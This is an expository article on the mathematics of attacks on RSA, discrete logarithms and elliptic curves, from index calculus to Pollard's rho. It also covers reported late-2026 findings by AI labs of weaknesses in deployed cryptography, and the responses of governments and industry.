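Suppose an attacker wants the x for which 5ˣ mod 103 = 71. She starts by finding the logarithms of the small primes 2 and 3. She computes powers of 5 and keeps any that factor completely into 2s, 3s and 5s. Most don't, such as 5³ mod 103 = 22 = 2 × 11. Apart from 5 and 25, which give no new information, the first two successes are

5⁶ mod 103 = 72 = 2³ × 3²,

5¹¹ mod 103 = 48 = 2⁴ × 3.

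Each success is called a relation. Logarithms turn products into sums, so if a and b are the logarithms of 2 and 3, then 3a + 2b = 6 and 4a + b = 11. These equations hold modulo 102, because the powers of 5 repeat after 102 steps. Their solution is a = 44 and b = 39.

The attacker then multiplies 71 by successive powers of 5 until the result modulo 103 is smooth. The first product, 71 × 5 mod 103 = 46 = 2 × 23, is not smooth, but the second, 71 × 5² mod 103 = 24 = 2³ × 3, is. Therefore x + 2 ≡ 3 × 44 + 39 = 171 (mod 102), which gives x = 67.

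Only the last step involves 71. Once the attacker knows the logarithms of the small primes, she can find any other logarithm modulo 103 with little computation. This matters for Diffie–Hellman because many servers use the same prime. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues spent a week on the first stage for a widely used 512-bit prime, and could then find individual logarithms in about a minute.

To factor a number N, an attacker uses relations to find two different squares with the same remainder modulo N. Take N = 1633. Subtracting 1633 from the squares of 41, 43 and 45 gives

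48 = 2⁴ × 3, 216 = 2³ × 3³ and 392 = 2³ × 7².

None of these is a square, but their product, 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ × 7², has only even exponents, so it equals 2016². So (41 × 43 × 45)² and 2016² have the same remainder modulo 1633. Reducing 41 × 43 × 45 and 2016 modulo 1633 gives 951 and 383. Therefore 1633 divides 951² − 383² = 568 × 1334, and 568 shares the factor 71 with 1633 = 23 × 71. For numbers of the size used in cryptography, linear algebra is used to find which relations to multiply.

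### From L[1/2] to L[1/3]

An attacker has to decide how large a prime to allow. Smooth numbers are very rare if she allows only a few primes. Allowing more primes lets her find each relation faster, but she then needs more relations and has to solve a larger system of equations.

The smaller the numbers she tests, the more likely they are to have only small prime factors. About one 50-digit number in 2,800 has no prime factor longer than 10 digits, compared with one 100-digit number in 36 billion. If she tests numbers of size about L[a], the best compromise gives a total running time of about L[a/2]. Early methods tested numbers whose length was a fixed fraction of N's, so a = 1 and the running time was L[1/2], as in Schroeppel's factoring method. Leonard Adleman published a method of this kind for discrete logarithms in 1979.

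The number field sieve, which grew out of a 1988 suggestion by Pollard, tests much smaller numbers. It starts by writing N in some base m. With m = 11, for example, 1633 = 11³ + 2 × 11² + 5 × 11 + 5, so the polynomial f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 5x + 5 equals 1633 at x = 11. The sieve then calculates both with the number 11 and with an abstract root of f, which behave the same way modulo 1633. For each pair of small numbers a and b, it tests whether

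a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 5ab² + 5b³

are both smooth. The pair a = 4, b = 1 gives −7 and 121 = 11², so it provides a relation.

The method gains nothing for a number as small as 1633. But for a 300-digit N and a polynomial of degree 5, the two numbers have only about 60 digits each when a and b are very small. In comparison, x² − N has at least about 150 digits for most x near √N. If the degree grows slowly with N, the numbers tested have size L[2/3], and the attack takes L[1/3] with a constant c of about 1.92. Daniel Gordon adapted the sieve to discrete logarithms modulo a prime in 1993. With the o(1) term set to zero, the formula puts the security of the 200-bit prime in Diffie and Hellman's estimate at about 42 bits instead of 100.

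Factoring has stayed at L[1/3] since then. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* lists a significantly faster method as an unsolved problem. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found one. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reported that, as of 28 November, no lab had published a factoring algorithm or shown a break of a real-size RSA key.

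### Factoring records

Researchers test the sieve on the RSA challenge numbers, which are products of two secret primes. In the table, a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The last column shows the work predicted by the L[1/3] formula, relative to RSA-768.

| Number | Bits | Date | Computing used | Predicted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years | 1 |
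| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years | 2.3 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years | 6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 41 |

Factoring RSA-240 took less than half as many core-years as factoring RSA-768, even though the formula predicts more than twice the work, because processors had become faster and the software had improved. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the same team factored RSA-240 and RSA-250 with CADO-NFS, a free implementation of the number field sieve. The team also computed a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime, which took about 3,100 core-years, over three times as many as factoring a number of the same length.

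The RSA-250 record lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors.

technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, summarises a longer version of Weis's account. Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs, the processors that companies use to train AI models, and managed the computation as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 of them. The work took ten days, so on average it used about 1,100 GPUs. Weis stressed that it did not meaningfully speed up the algorithm and did not threaten 2048-bit RSA keys, but considered 1024-bit keys vulnerable to anyone with a data centre's worth of GPUs.

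The formula supports this. It predicts that a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs could complete in less than six months. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896, which would mean roughly a trillion GPU-years. These figures leave out memory, a serious constraint in the linear algebra. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents also found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but 2048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

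### What mathematicians have proved about factoring

The L[1/3] running time is heuristic because its derivation assumes that the numbers in the sieve are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. This assumption fits experience, but no one has proved it. The best proven bound for a randomised algorithm had been L[1/2, 1] since 1992.

On 25 November 2026, Google Research released a paper proving an L[1/3] bound for a factoring algorithm. Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Gemini 4, wrote the paper, according to 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026). The algorithm is a Las Vegas algorithm, so its running time depends on chance but its answer is always right. However, the constant c in its bound is 105 instead of 1.92. For a 2048-bit number, this gives about 2⁶³⁸² steps, far more than are needed to divide by every number up to √N. The new bound is lower than the 1992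 bound only for numbers with more than about 60 trillion bits. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identified Google's papers as a likely source of the factoring rumours, and quoted Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, who saw no reason to change recommended key lengths.

Deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, had a much weaker guarantee of about N^(1/5) steps, or 2⁴¹⁰ for a 2048-bit number. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) reduced this to N^(o(1)) in October, less than a day after the refutations of ETH appeared. The algorithm finds the smallest prime factor by using the counting method from the refutations to count divisors that start with given bits. A second Google paper also gives a subexponential bound for deterministic factoring. None of these results makes factoring faster in practice.

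### Fields of small characteristic

The field with 2ⁿ elements consists of polynomials of degree less than n whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. After each multiplication, we reduce the product modulo a fixed polynomial of degree n. The characteristic of a field is the number of 1s we must add to get 0. It is 2 here and 103 for the remainders modulo 103. Index calculus also works in the fields with 2ⁿ elements, with low-degree polynomials in place of small primes.

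Don Coppersmith found an L[1/3] algorithm for characteristic 2 in 1984, several years before the number field sieve. He used the fact that (A + B)² = A² + B² in these fields, because the middle term 2AB is zero. His example was the field with 2¹²⁷ elements, where we can set x¹²⁷ = x + 1. Choose two polynomials A and B of degree at most 10, and let C = Ax³² + B. Then

C⁴ = A⁴x¹²⁸ + B⁴ = A⁴(x² + x) + B⁴.

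Both C and the right-hand side have degree at most 42, while a typical element of the field has degree close to 126. If both factor into low-degree polynomials, they give a relation. In larger fields, the degrees grow roughly as n^(2/3), so the running time is L[1/3] for the same reason as in the number field sieve.

Later researchers improved the constant and extended the method to other small characteristics, but they did not lower the 1/3. *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2016) describes progress as "essentially static for nearly thirty years". Designers chose field sizes on the assumption that L[1/3] was close to the true difficulty, as they still do for RSA.

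### The collapse of 2013

In February 2013, Antoine Joux announced an algorithm with running time L[1/4]. At about the same time, Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel independently found a similar way to generate relations. In June, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues (2013), in *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*, reduced the running time to n^(O(log n)) for a field whose elements take n bits to write. This quasi-polynomial running time is only slightly slower than polynomial.

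These algorithms rely on an identity that holds when the coefficients come from a field with q elements:

x^q − x = the product of (x − a) over all q elements a.

For example, with coefficients modulo 5, x⁵ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). In the field of 625 elements where x⁴ = 2, we have x⁵ = 2x, so the left-hand side is x. Cancelling x from both sides gives (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) = 1, so the logarithms of these four elements add up to zero, and we have found this relation without searching for smooth elements.

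To get more relations, the attacker replaces x in the identity with a fraction (ax + b)/(cx + d) and clears the denominators. The right-hand side is still a product of linear polynomials, up to a constant. On the left, (ax + b)^q equals a^q·x^q + b^q, because raising to the power q preserves sums in these fields. The attacker represents the field so that x^q equals a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most 2, which keeps the left-hand side's degree at 3 or less. About one in six cubics splits into linear factors, regardless of field size.

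The coefficients a, b, c and d come from a field with q² elements, so there are about q² linear polynomials and about q³ different equations. If q = 64, there are 4,096 unknown logarithms and about 262,000 equations. Roughly 44,000 of these equations should be useful, more than ten times the number needed.

The attacker still has to express her target in terms of linear polynomials. This step, called the descent, takes most of the time in Joux's algorithm. Barbulescu and colleagues sped it up by using the identity again, replacing x with (aP + b)/(cP + d) for a target polynomial P of degree D. The right-hand side becomes a product of polynomials of the form P plus a constant, and the left-hand side has degree at most 3D. For a fixed fraction of these substitutions, the left-hand side splits into factors of degree at most D/2. With about q² such equations, the attacker can eliminate the other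 polynomials on the right and express the logarithm of P in terms of the logarithms of polynomials of degree at most D/2.

A target of degree 1,000 becomes linear after ten halvings. Each halving replaces one polynomial with up to about q²D others, so the number of polynomials grows by a polynomial factor about log n times, for a total of n^(O(log n)).

This descent is too slow for small fields. When D is large, a random polynomial of degree 3D splits into factors of degree at most D/2 only about once in 51,000 tries, so q³ equations are enough only if q is larger than about 51,000. Practical attacks use the free relations but combine several other kinds of descent.

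The records still grew very quickly. Before 2013, the largest characteristic-2 field in which anyone had computed discrete logarithms had 2⁶¹³ elements. Joux reached 2¹⁷⁷⁸ in February 2013 and 2⁶¹⁶⁸ in May, using less than 550 core-hours for the second computation. In 2019, Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues reached 2³⁰⁷⁵⁰ with about 2,900 core-years. These later records used fields whose exponents suit the method. Fields with prime exponents are harder, and Kleinjung's 2014 computation for 2¹²⁷⁹ took about four core-years.

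### From heuristic to theorem

Barbulescu and colleagues assumed that every field they needed has a suitable representation and that the polynomials in the descent split as often as random ones. Qi Cheng, Daqing Wan and Jincheng Zhuang showed that the second assumption needs care by finding "traps", polynomials for which the descent fails.

*On the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbragel, 2018) proved that another algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time in infinitely many fields of each characteristic. *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic* (Kleinjung and Wesolowski, 2019) then proved a quasi-polynomial bound for all fields of fixed characteristic, using elliptic curves to represent the fields. Its algorithm takes expected time (pn)^(2 log₂ n + O(1)) in the field with pⁿ elements.

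The old assumption that discrete logarithms take L[1/3] time is therefore provably false for fields of small characteristic. But the theorem's bound is far above the running time of real attacks. Ignoring the O(1) term, it gives about 2⁴⁷⁴ steps for the field with 2³⁰⁷⁵⁰ elements, while the 2019 computation took roughly 2⁶⁸ processor cycles.

### The pairing systems that fell

The systems most affected were those based on pairings, which map points on certain curves into a finite field and preserve discrete logarithms. An attacker who can find logarithms in the field can therefore find them on the curve. Curves over fields of characteristic 2 and 3 were popular in research because they made pairings fast. Short signatures, one of the first applications of pairings, originally used characteristic 3.

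One proposal, which its designers expected to provide 128 bits of security, used a curve over the field with 2³⁶⁷ elements, whose pairing leads to a field with 2⁴⁴⁰⁴ elements. In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel solved discrete logarithms in the larger field in about 52,000 core-hours, or six core-years. Another system designed for 128 bits used an elliptic curve over the field with 2¹²²³ elements. Gora Adj, Alfred Menezes and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that the new algorithms did not affect it, but the following year Granger and colleagues lowered the estimate of its security to 59 bits. In 2016 Adj, Menezes and colleagues also broke a characteristic-3 system designed for 128 bits, using about 200 core-years.

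Few of these systems were widely used, so the break did little damage outside research. Most deployed pairings already used fields of large characteristic, where the quasi-polynomial algorithm does not apply. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu weakened these pairings too, though less severely, by improving the number field sieve for fields with p¹² elements and similar sizes. The estimated security of a popular curve with a prime p of about 256 bits fell from 128 bits to around 100, and some designers switched to larger primes.

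### Why prime fields and factoring escaped

The quasi-polynomial algorithm needs q to be at most about as large as k, the field's degree over the field with q elements. Barbulescu and colleagues found that for larger q it loses its quasi-polynomial speed, but still beats the older methods as long as q is below about L[1/3]. In a prime field, k is 1 and q is the prime itself, so with a 2048-bit prime, the product on the right-hand side of the identity would have about 2²⁰⁴⁸ factors.

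The method works because x^q can equal a polynomial of low degree and because raising to the power q preserves sums. Replacing the polynomials with whole numbers loses both properties, since whole numbers have no variable x to substitute into and (a + b)^q generally differs from a^q + b^q. The relations used in factoring also come from whole numbers, so the method fails there for the same reason. Nobody has proved that whole numbers have no other source of easily found relations.

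In October 2026, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* confirmed that discrete logarithms modulo a large prime still take subexponential time. The survey also notes that index calculus has no known general counterpart on elliptic curves, whose points have no obvious equivalent of small primes.

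## Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves

Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed in 1985 that Diffie–Hellman could use the points of an elliptic curve instead of numbers modulo a prime. Index calculus had no obvious counterpart for elliptic curves, so keys could be much shorter. Cryptographers expect a 256-bit curve to provide 128 bits of security, for which RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits. Browsers, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies now depend on such curves.

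### Adding points

An elliptic curve over a finite field is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, plus an extra point O that acts as zero. To add two points, we take the line through them, find the third point where it meets the curve, and reverse the sign of that point's y-coordinate. To double a point, we use the tangent instead. The negative of (x, y) is (x, −y).

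The point P = (5, 1) lies on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. The tangent at P has slope (3 × 5² + 2)/(2 × 1), which is 13 modulo 17. The x-coordinate of 2P is 13² − 5 − 5 = 159, or 6 modulo 17, and 2P = (6, 3). The multiples of P include all 19 points of the curve, ending with 19P = O. On a 256-bit curve, a user can compute xP with about 256 doublings and at most as many additions. An attacker has to recover x from P and Q = xP.

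### Pollard's rho

The best public attack on a well-chosen curve is still Pollard's rho method, from 1978. The attacker walks from point to point by a rule that depends only on her current position, and records each point as a combination of P and Q. Suppose Q = (9, 16) on the curve above. She divides the current point's x-coordinate by 3, then adds P if the remainder is 0, doubles the point if it is 1, and adds Q if it is 2.

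| Combination | Point | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 1) | add Q |
| P + Q | (16, 13) | double |
| 2P + 2Q | (0, 11) | add P |
| 3P + 2Q | (16, 4) | double |
| 6P + 4Q | (0, 6) | add P |
| 7P + 4Q | (13, 7) | double |
| 14P + 8Q | (10, 11) | double |
| 28P + 16Q | (16, 4) | |

The walk has returned to (16, 4), so 28P + 16Q = 3P + 2Q and therefore 25P + 14Q = O. Since Q = xP, 19 must divide 25 + 14x, which gives x = 5. From here the walk would repeat the same loop, and the tail leading into the loop makes the path look like the Greek letter ρ. She could also have stopped at the fourth point, because it is the negative of the second.

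In a group of N points, a random walk usually repeats itself after a little more than √N steps, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. On a 256-bit curve, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps. The method needs little memory, and many machines can share the work. In 2009 Joppe Bos and colleagues used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to solve a discrete logarithm on a 112-bit curve in six months. A 256-bit curve would take 2⁷² times as long.

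Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that an attacker who can only add, subtract and compare points can't do much better. After m operations she has about m combinations of P and Q. Two different combinations can be equal for at most one value of x, so comparing all the pairs tests at most m²/2 of the N possible values. This lower bound relies on no unproven assumption, but it covers only attacks that ignore the points' coordinates.

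### Why index calculus found no foothold

Index calculus modulo a prime relies on treating a remainder as an ordinary whole number and factoring it. Miller considered a matching step for curves, treating the curve as one over the rational numbers and writing each point as a sum of a few small points. He saw that there are too few small points to do this.

For example, P = (3, 5) lies on the rational curve y² = x³ − 2. The x-coordinates of P, 2P, 3P and 4P are

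3, 129/100, 164323/29241 and 2340922881/58675600.

The number of digits in the numerator grows as the square of the multiple, so the numerator for 100P has nearly 6,000 digits. A huge number of whole numbers with up to 6,000 digits have only small prime factors, but only about 200 multiples of P, counting negatives, have numerators that short.

Some elliptic curves over the rational numbers have several independent points from which to build the others, and these curves have more small points. But Joseph Silverman and Joe Suzuki estimated in 1998 that index calculus would need curves with far more independent points than anyone knew how to construct. Even with such a curve, nobody knows a fast way to find a small rational point that matches a given point modulo p, whereas an attacker can turn a remainder into a whole number without any work.

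Silverman then tried the steps in the opposite order and called the method xedni calculus, from "index" spelled backwards. The attacker takes up to nine random combinations of P and Q and lifts each to a point with rational coordinates. She then looks for a curve with rational coefficients that passes through all the lifted points and matches the original curve modulo p. A cubic equation in two variables has ten coefficients, so she can always find a cubic curve through nine points. If the lifted points satisfy a relation, such as the first plus twice the second equalling the third, the same relation holds modulo p and gives her x.

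The idea worried people at first, partly because Koblitz noticed that a version of it would also attack factoring and ordinary discrete logarithms. Michael Jacobson, Koblitz, Silverman and two colleagues then showed why it almost always fails. The lifted points are nearly always independent. When they are dependent, under plausible assumptions, the relation between them has coefficients below a bound that does not depend on p. The number of relations with such small coefficients is therefore also bounded, and random combinations of P and Q satisfy each one with probability about 1/p. The attacker would need on the order of p attempts, many more than the √p steps of Pollard's method.

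### Low embedding degree

Several kinds of curve are vulnerable to attacks much faster than Pollard's method. In the early 1990s Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone found an attack that uses a pairing e, for which e(xP, R) = e(P, R)^x. Computing e(P, R) and e(Q, R) for a suitable R moves the problem into a finite field, where index calculus works.

The field has pᵏ elements, where the embedding degree k is the smallest positive integer for which the size of the group divides pᵏ − 1. For the 19-point curve above, k is 9, so the pairing turns a problem about 19 points into one in a field of about 119 billion elements. On a random 256-bit curve, k is normally so large that nobody could write down an element of the field. But the curve y² = x³ + x has p + 1 points whenever p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Since p + 1 divides p² − 1, k is at most 2. With a 256-bit prime,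 the attack moves the problem into a field of at most 512 bits, where the number field sieve can feasibly solve it.

Designers of pairing-based systems need a fairly low k to make the pairing usable, so they have to make the field large enough to be secure. BN254, which Ethereum uses, has a 254-bit prime and k = 12, according to the software documentation site docs.rs, so the field has about 3,048 bits. Because of the 2016 improvement to the number field sieve, the draft internet standard *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) puts BN254 at no more than 100 bits of security.

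### Anomalous curves

A curve is anomalous if it has exactly p points modulo p. Around 1998, Nigel Smart, Igor Semaev, and the team of Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki independently found that discrete logarithms on these curves can be computed in polynomial time.

The attack moves the problem to a group where the operation is ordinary addition. A simpler example is the group of numbers of the form 1 + 7k modulo 49. Multiplying two of them adds their k's, so (1 + 7 × 2)(1 + 7 × 3) = 330, which equals 36, or 1 + 7 × 5, modulo 49. Finding a logarithm in this group takes one division modulo 7. On a curve modulo p², the points that reduce to O modulo p behave the same way, and a single number modulo p describes each one.

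The attacker lifts P and Q to points P′ and Q′ on a curve modulo p². The difference Q′ − xP′ reduces to O modulo p, so it is one of these special points, and multiplying it by p gives zero. Therefore pQ′ = x(pP′). On an anomalous curve pP = O, so pP′ and pQ′ are also special points, and dividing the number for pQ′ by the number for pP′ gives x. If pP′ is zero, she picks another lift. On other curves she would have to multiply by the group size instead of p to reach the special points, which would leave an unknown error in the answer. Designers count the points on a curve before using it and reject it if there are p of them.

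### Weil descent

Some curves use a field that contains a smaller field. For example, we can write each element of the field with 2¹⁵⁵ elements as five elements of the field with 2³¹, because 155 = 5 × 31. The curve's equation in two unknowns then becomes five equations in ten unknowns. In 1998 Gerhard Frey suggested looking for a more complicated curve among the solutions to these equations, and in 2000 Pierrick Gaudry, Florian Hess and Smart showed how to find one in characteristic 2.

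The complicated curve's group does have small elements. We can represent its elements by polynomials and factor these into polynomials of low degree, so index calculus works. In 2001 Jacobson, Menezes and Andreas Stein used the method to solve a discrete logarithm on a curve over the field with 2¹²⁴ elements. But if the new curve is too complicated, the attack is slower than Pollard's. Menezes and Minghua Qu showed that this happens for fields with 2ⁿ elements whenever n is a prime between 160 and 600. The attack does not apply to curves over prime fields, such as P-256, because a prime field contains no smaller field.

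### Summation polynomials

In 2004 Semaev found equations that test whether points can add up to O using only their x-coordinates. For three points on y² = x³ + ax + b, the equation is

(x₁ − x₂)²x₃² − 2((x₁ + x₂)(x₁x₂ + a) + 2b)x₃ + (x₁x₂ − a)² − 4b(x₁ + x₂) = 0.

On the earlier curve, the points P, 2P and −3P sum to O and have x-coordinates 5, 6 and 10. With these values, the left-hand side is −6,324 = −372 × 17, which is 0 modulo 17.

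An attacker can use longer versions of this equation for index calculus on points with small x-coordinates, without any rational curves. In a prime field, though, nobody knows a fast way to find the small solutions. (The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 speed up the search only for enormous keys.)

Gaudry and Claus Diem applied the equations more successfully to fields with qⁿ elements, counting an x-coordinate as small if it lies in the field with q elements. One equation over the large field then splits into n equations over the small one, in n unknowns. For fixed n, the attack takes about q^(2−2/n) steps, compared with q^(n/2) for Pollard's. With q = 2⁶⁴ and n = 4, these are 2⁹⁶ and 2¹²⁸, though the first leaves out a factor that grows quickly with n. In 2011 Diem proved that the attack takes subexponential time if n grows without limit but more slowly than log q. So the assumption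 that elliptic curve logarithms take exponential time is false for some families of fields.

The dispute is about fields with 2ⁿ elements where n is prime, which contain no useful smaller field. In 2012 Christophe Petit and Jean-Jacques Quisquater, building on work by Jean-Charles Faugère and others, used polynomials of low degree as the small x-coordinates. They estimated a running time of about 2^(cn^(2/3) log n), which would beat Pollard's method only when n exceeds about 2,000, and standard binary curves stop at n = 571. In 2015 Semaev made a more optimistic estimate, which would have affected some of these curves.

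Both estimates rely on a guess about how hard the equations are to solve. The usual solver multiplies equations together and looks for cancellations. For example, it can multiply xy = z by z and xz = 1 by y to get xyz = z² and xyz = y. Together these give z² = y, which has a lower degree than the products. The estimates assume that the solver finishes soon after such drops in degree begin. Ming-Deh Huang, Michiel Kosters and Sze Ling Yeo argued in 2015 that this assumption can be badly wrong for these systems. Experiments have not settled whether it holds, because they are feasible only for small fields. Nobody has published a break of a standard binary curve using this method.

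### The seeds of the NIST curves

Most software uses a few standard curves. The US standards agency NIST published a set in 2000 that includes P-256 and P-384, where the number is the length of the prime in bits. Both have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and a hash function produced each b from a seed that the NSA supplied. The hash was meant to stop anyone from choosing b freely. But if the NSA had secretly known how to attack one curve in a billion, it could have found one by trying about a billion seeds. It was reasonable to suspect this, since the agency had put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

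*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) describes how the origin of the seeds was found. In 2014 Jerry Solinas of the NSA told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that the seeds were hashes of a humorous English message, which Solinas could no longer remember exactly. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the message in October 2023. Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty on 15 October 2026 after a large brute-force search, and Valsorda verified the result. Solinas had included a date in the input. Cook concludes that Solinas chose the seeds in good faith.

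The finding removes the main reason to think that someone chose these curves because they had a hidden flaw. It has no bearing on a weakness that all curves of the same size share. Valsorda responded by recommending the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519. Seven weeks later he advised people to abandon the 256-bit versions of both.

### What the companies and governments have stated

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a press release that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had reported. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies wrote, without naming an algorithm, that they saw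 no "immediate and widespread threat".

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the centre added that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the post-quantum ones.

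In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not programming errors, and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

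### What the press has reported

The New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic curve cryptography and that its severity is unknown. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the report. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. The companies said they "separately found" it, which is not quite the same as replication, but both accounts could be true if OpenAI knew there was something to find. The sources also said that the threat was more than theoretical and that exploiting the weakness would not take a quantum computer.

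Other reports describe how the companies and the government reacted. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms and factoring. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the article. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on such research at AI companies.

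### Inference and rumour

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) pointed to elliptic curves five days before the New York Times did, based on a close reading of the NSA's technical advisory. The advisory lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521", a signature system based on the Curve25519 family, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. It accepts P-384 and 3072-bit RSA as temporary choices. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in building quantum computers.

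The list alone is weak evidence of a new attack. Ryan Hurst notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the same choices would appear with or without a new attack. Garrett adds in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm in each family, so leaving out Curve25519 does not mean that it is insecure. Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that national security systems already faced a deadline on 1 January, which could also explain the timing.

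Later evidence supports Valsorda's conclusion more strongly than the list does. On 3 December the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had called P-256 broken, meaning that it offers less security than intended. int08h reports that Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Replacing the keys is a lot of work, so the plan seems to be stronger evidence than anonymous gossip, though Google may just be cautious. It is less clear that RSA is safe. The NSA's list does not include it, but Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

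The most specific rumour is that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Cook (2026) reported this speculation on 5 December in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. If the rumour is true, a 256-bit curve has about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so an attack would take about seven trillion times less work. A 384-bit curve would have 128 bits, down from 192.

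Cook estimates that the energy for 2⁸⁵ steps would cost about $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Doing this at that price probably requires special-purpose chips. A single GPU running ten billion steps a second would need about 120 million years. It is also unknown how much computation each step of the rumoured algorithm takes. Marin Ivezic, another writer whom Tsai quotes, heard from sources that the lab would need six months or more to demonstrate its attack, which would fit a computation that the lab could barely afford.

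An algorithm that takes 2^(N/3) steps would greatly reduce security in practice, but it would not refute the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists, because 2^(N/3) is still exponential. By Shoup's theorem, the algorithm would also have to use something specific to curves, unless it did most of the work in advance. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in 2012 that 2^(N/3) steps are enough for any group of N-bit size once someone has built a suitable table. For 256 bits, building the table takes about 2¹⁷¹ steps, so the rumoured attack can't work this way if it is practical. Wang (2026) suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency found the weakness long ago.

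The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, went further than the governments had. On 6 December it warned that BN254 should be treated as insecure and advised users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers the system vulnerable to today's computers but the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

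Those wallets use another 256-bit curve, so the N/3 rumour would give them and BN254 about the same security. The foundation may have an attack through the pairing in mind, or it may trust BN254 less because its security margin was already thin. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, was also worried about BLS12-381, the pairing curve that protects the votes of Ethereum's validators. Its prime has 381 bits, but its group has only about 2²⁵⁵ elements. According to Halvorsen's *Buterin* (2026), he described the curve on 6 December as "maybe within nation-state reach", citing unverified "whisper networks". Three days earlier, nine Bitcoin developers had written that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information.

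## Lattice problems and worst-case to average-case reductions

Shor's quantum algorithm has no known counterpart for general lattices, so designers used them to build systems that should withstand quantum computers. Zong (2025), in *The Mathematical Foundation of Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that three of the four schemes NIST selected in 2022 rely on lattice theory. Two of them became standards in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

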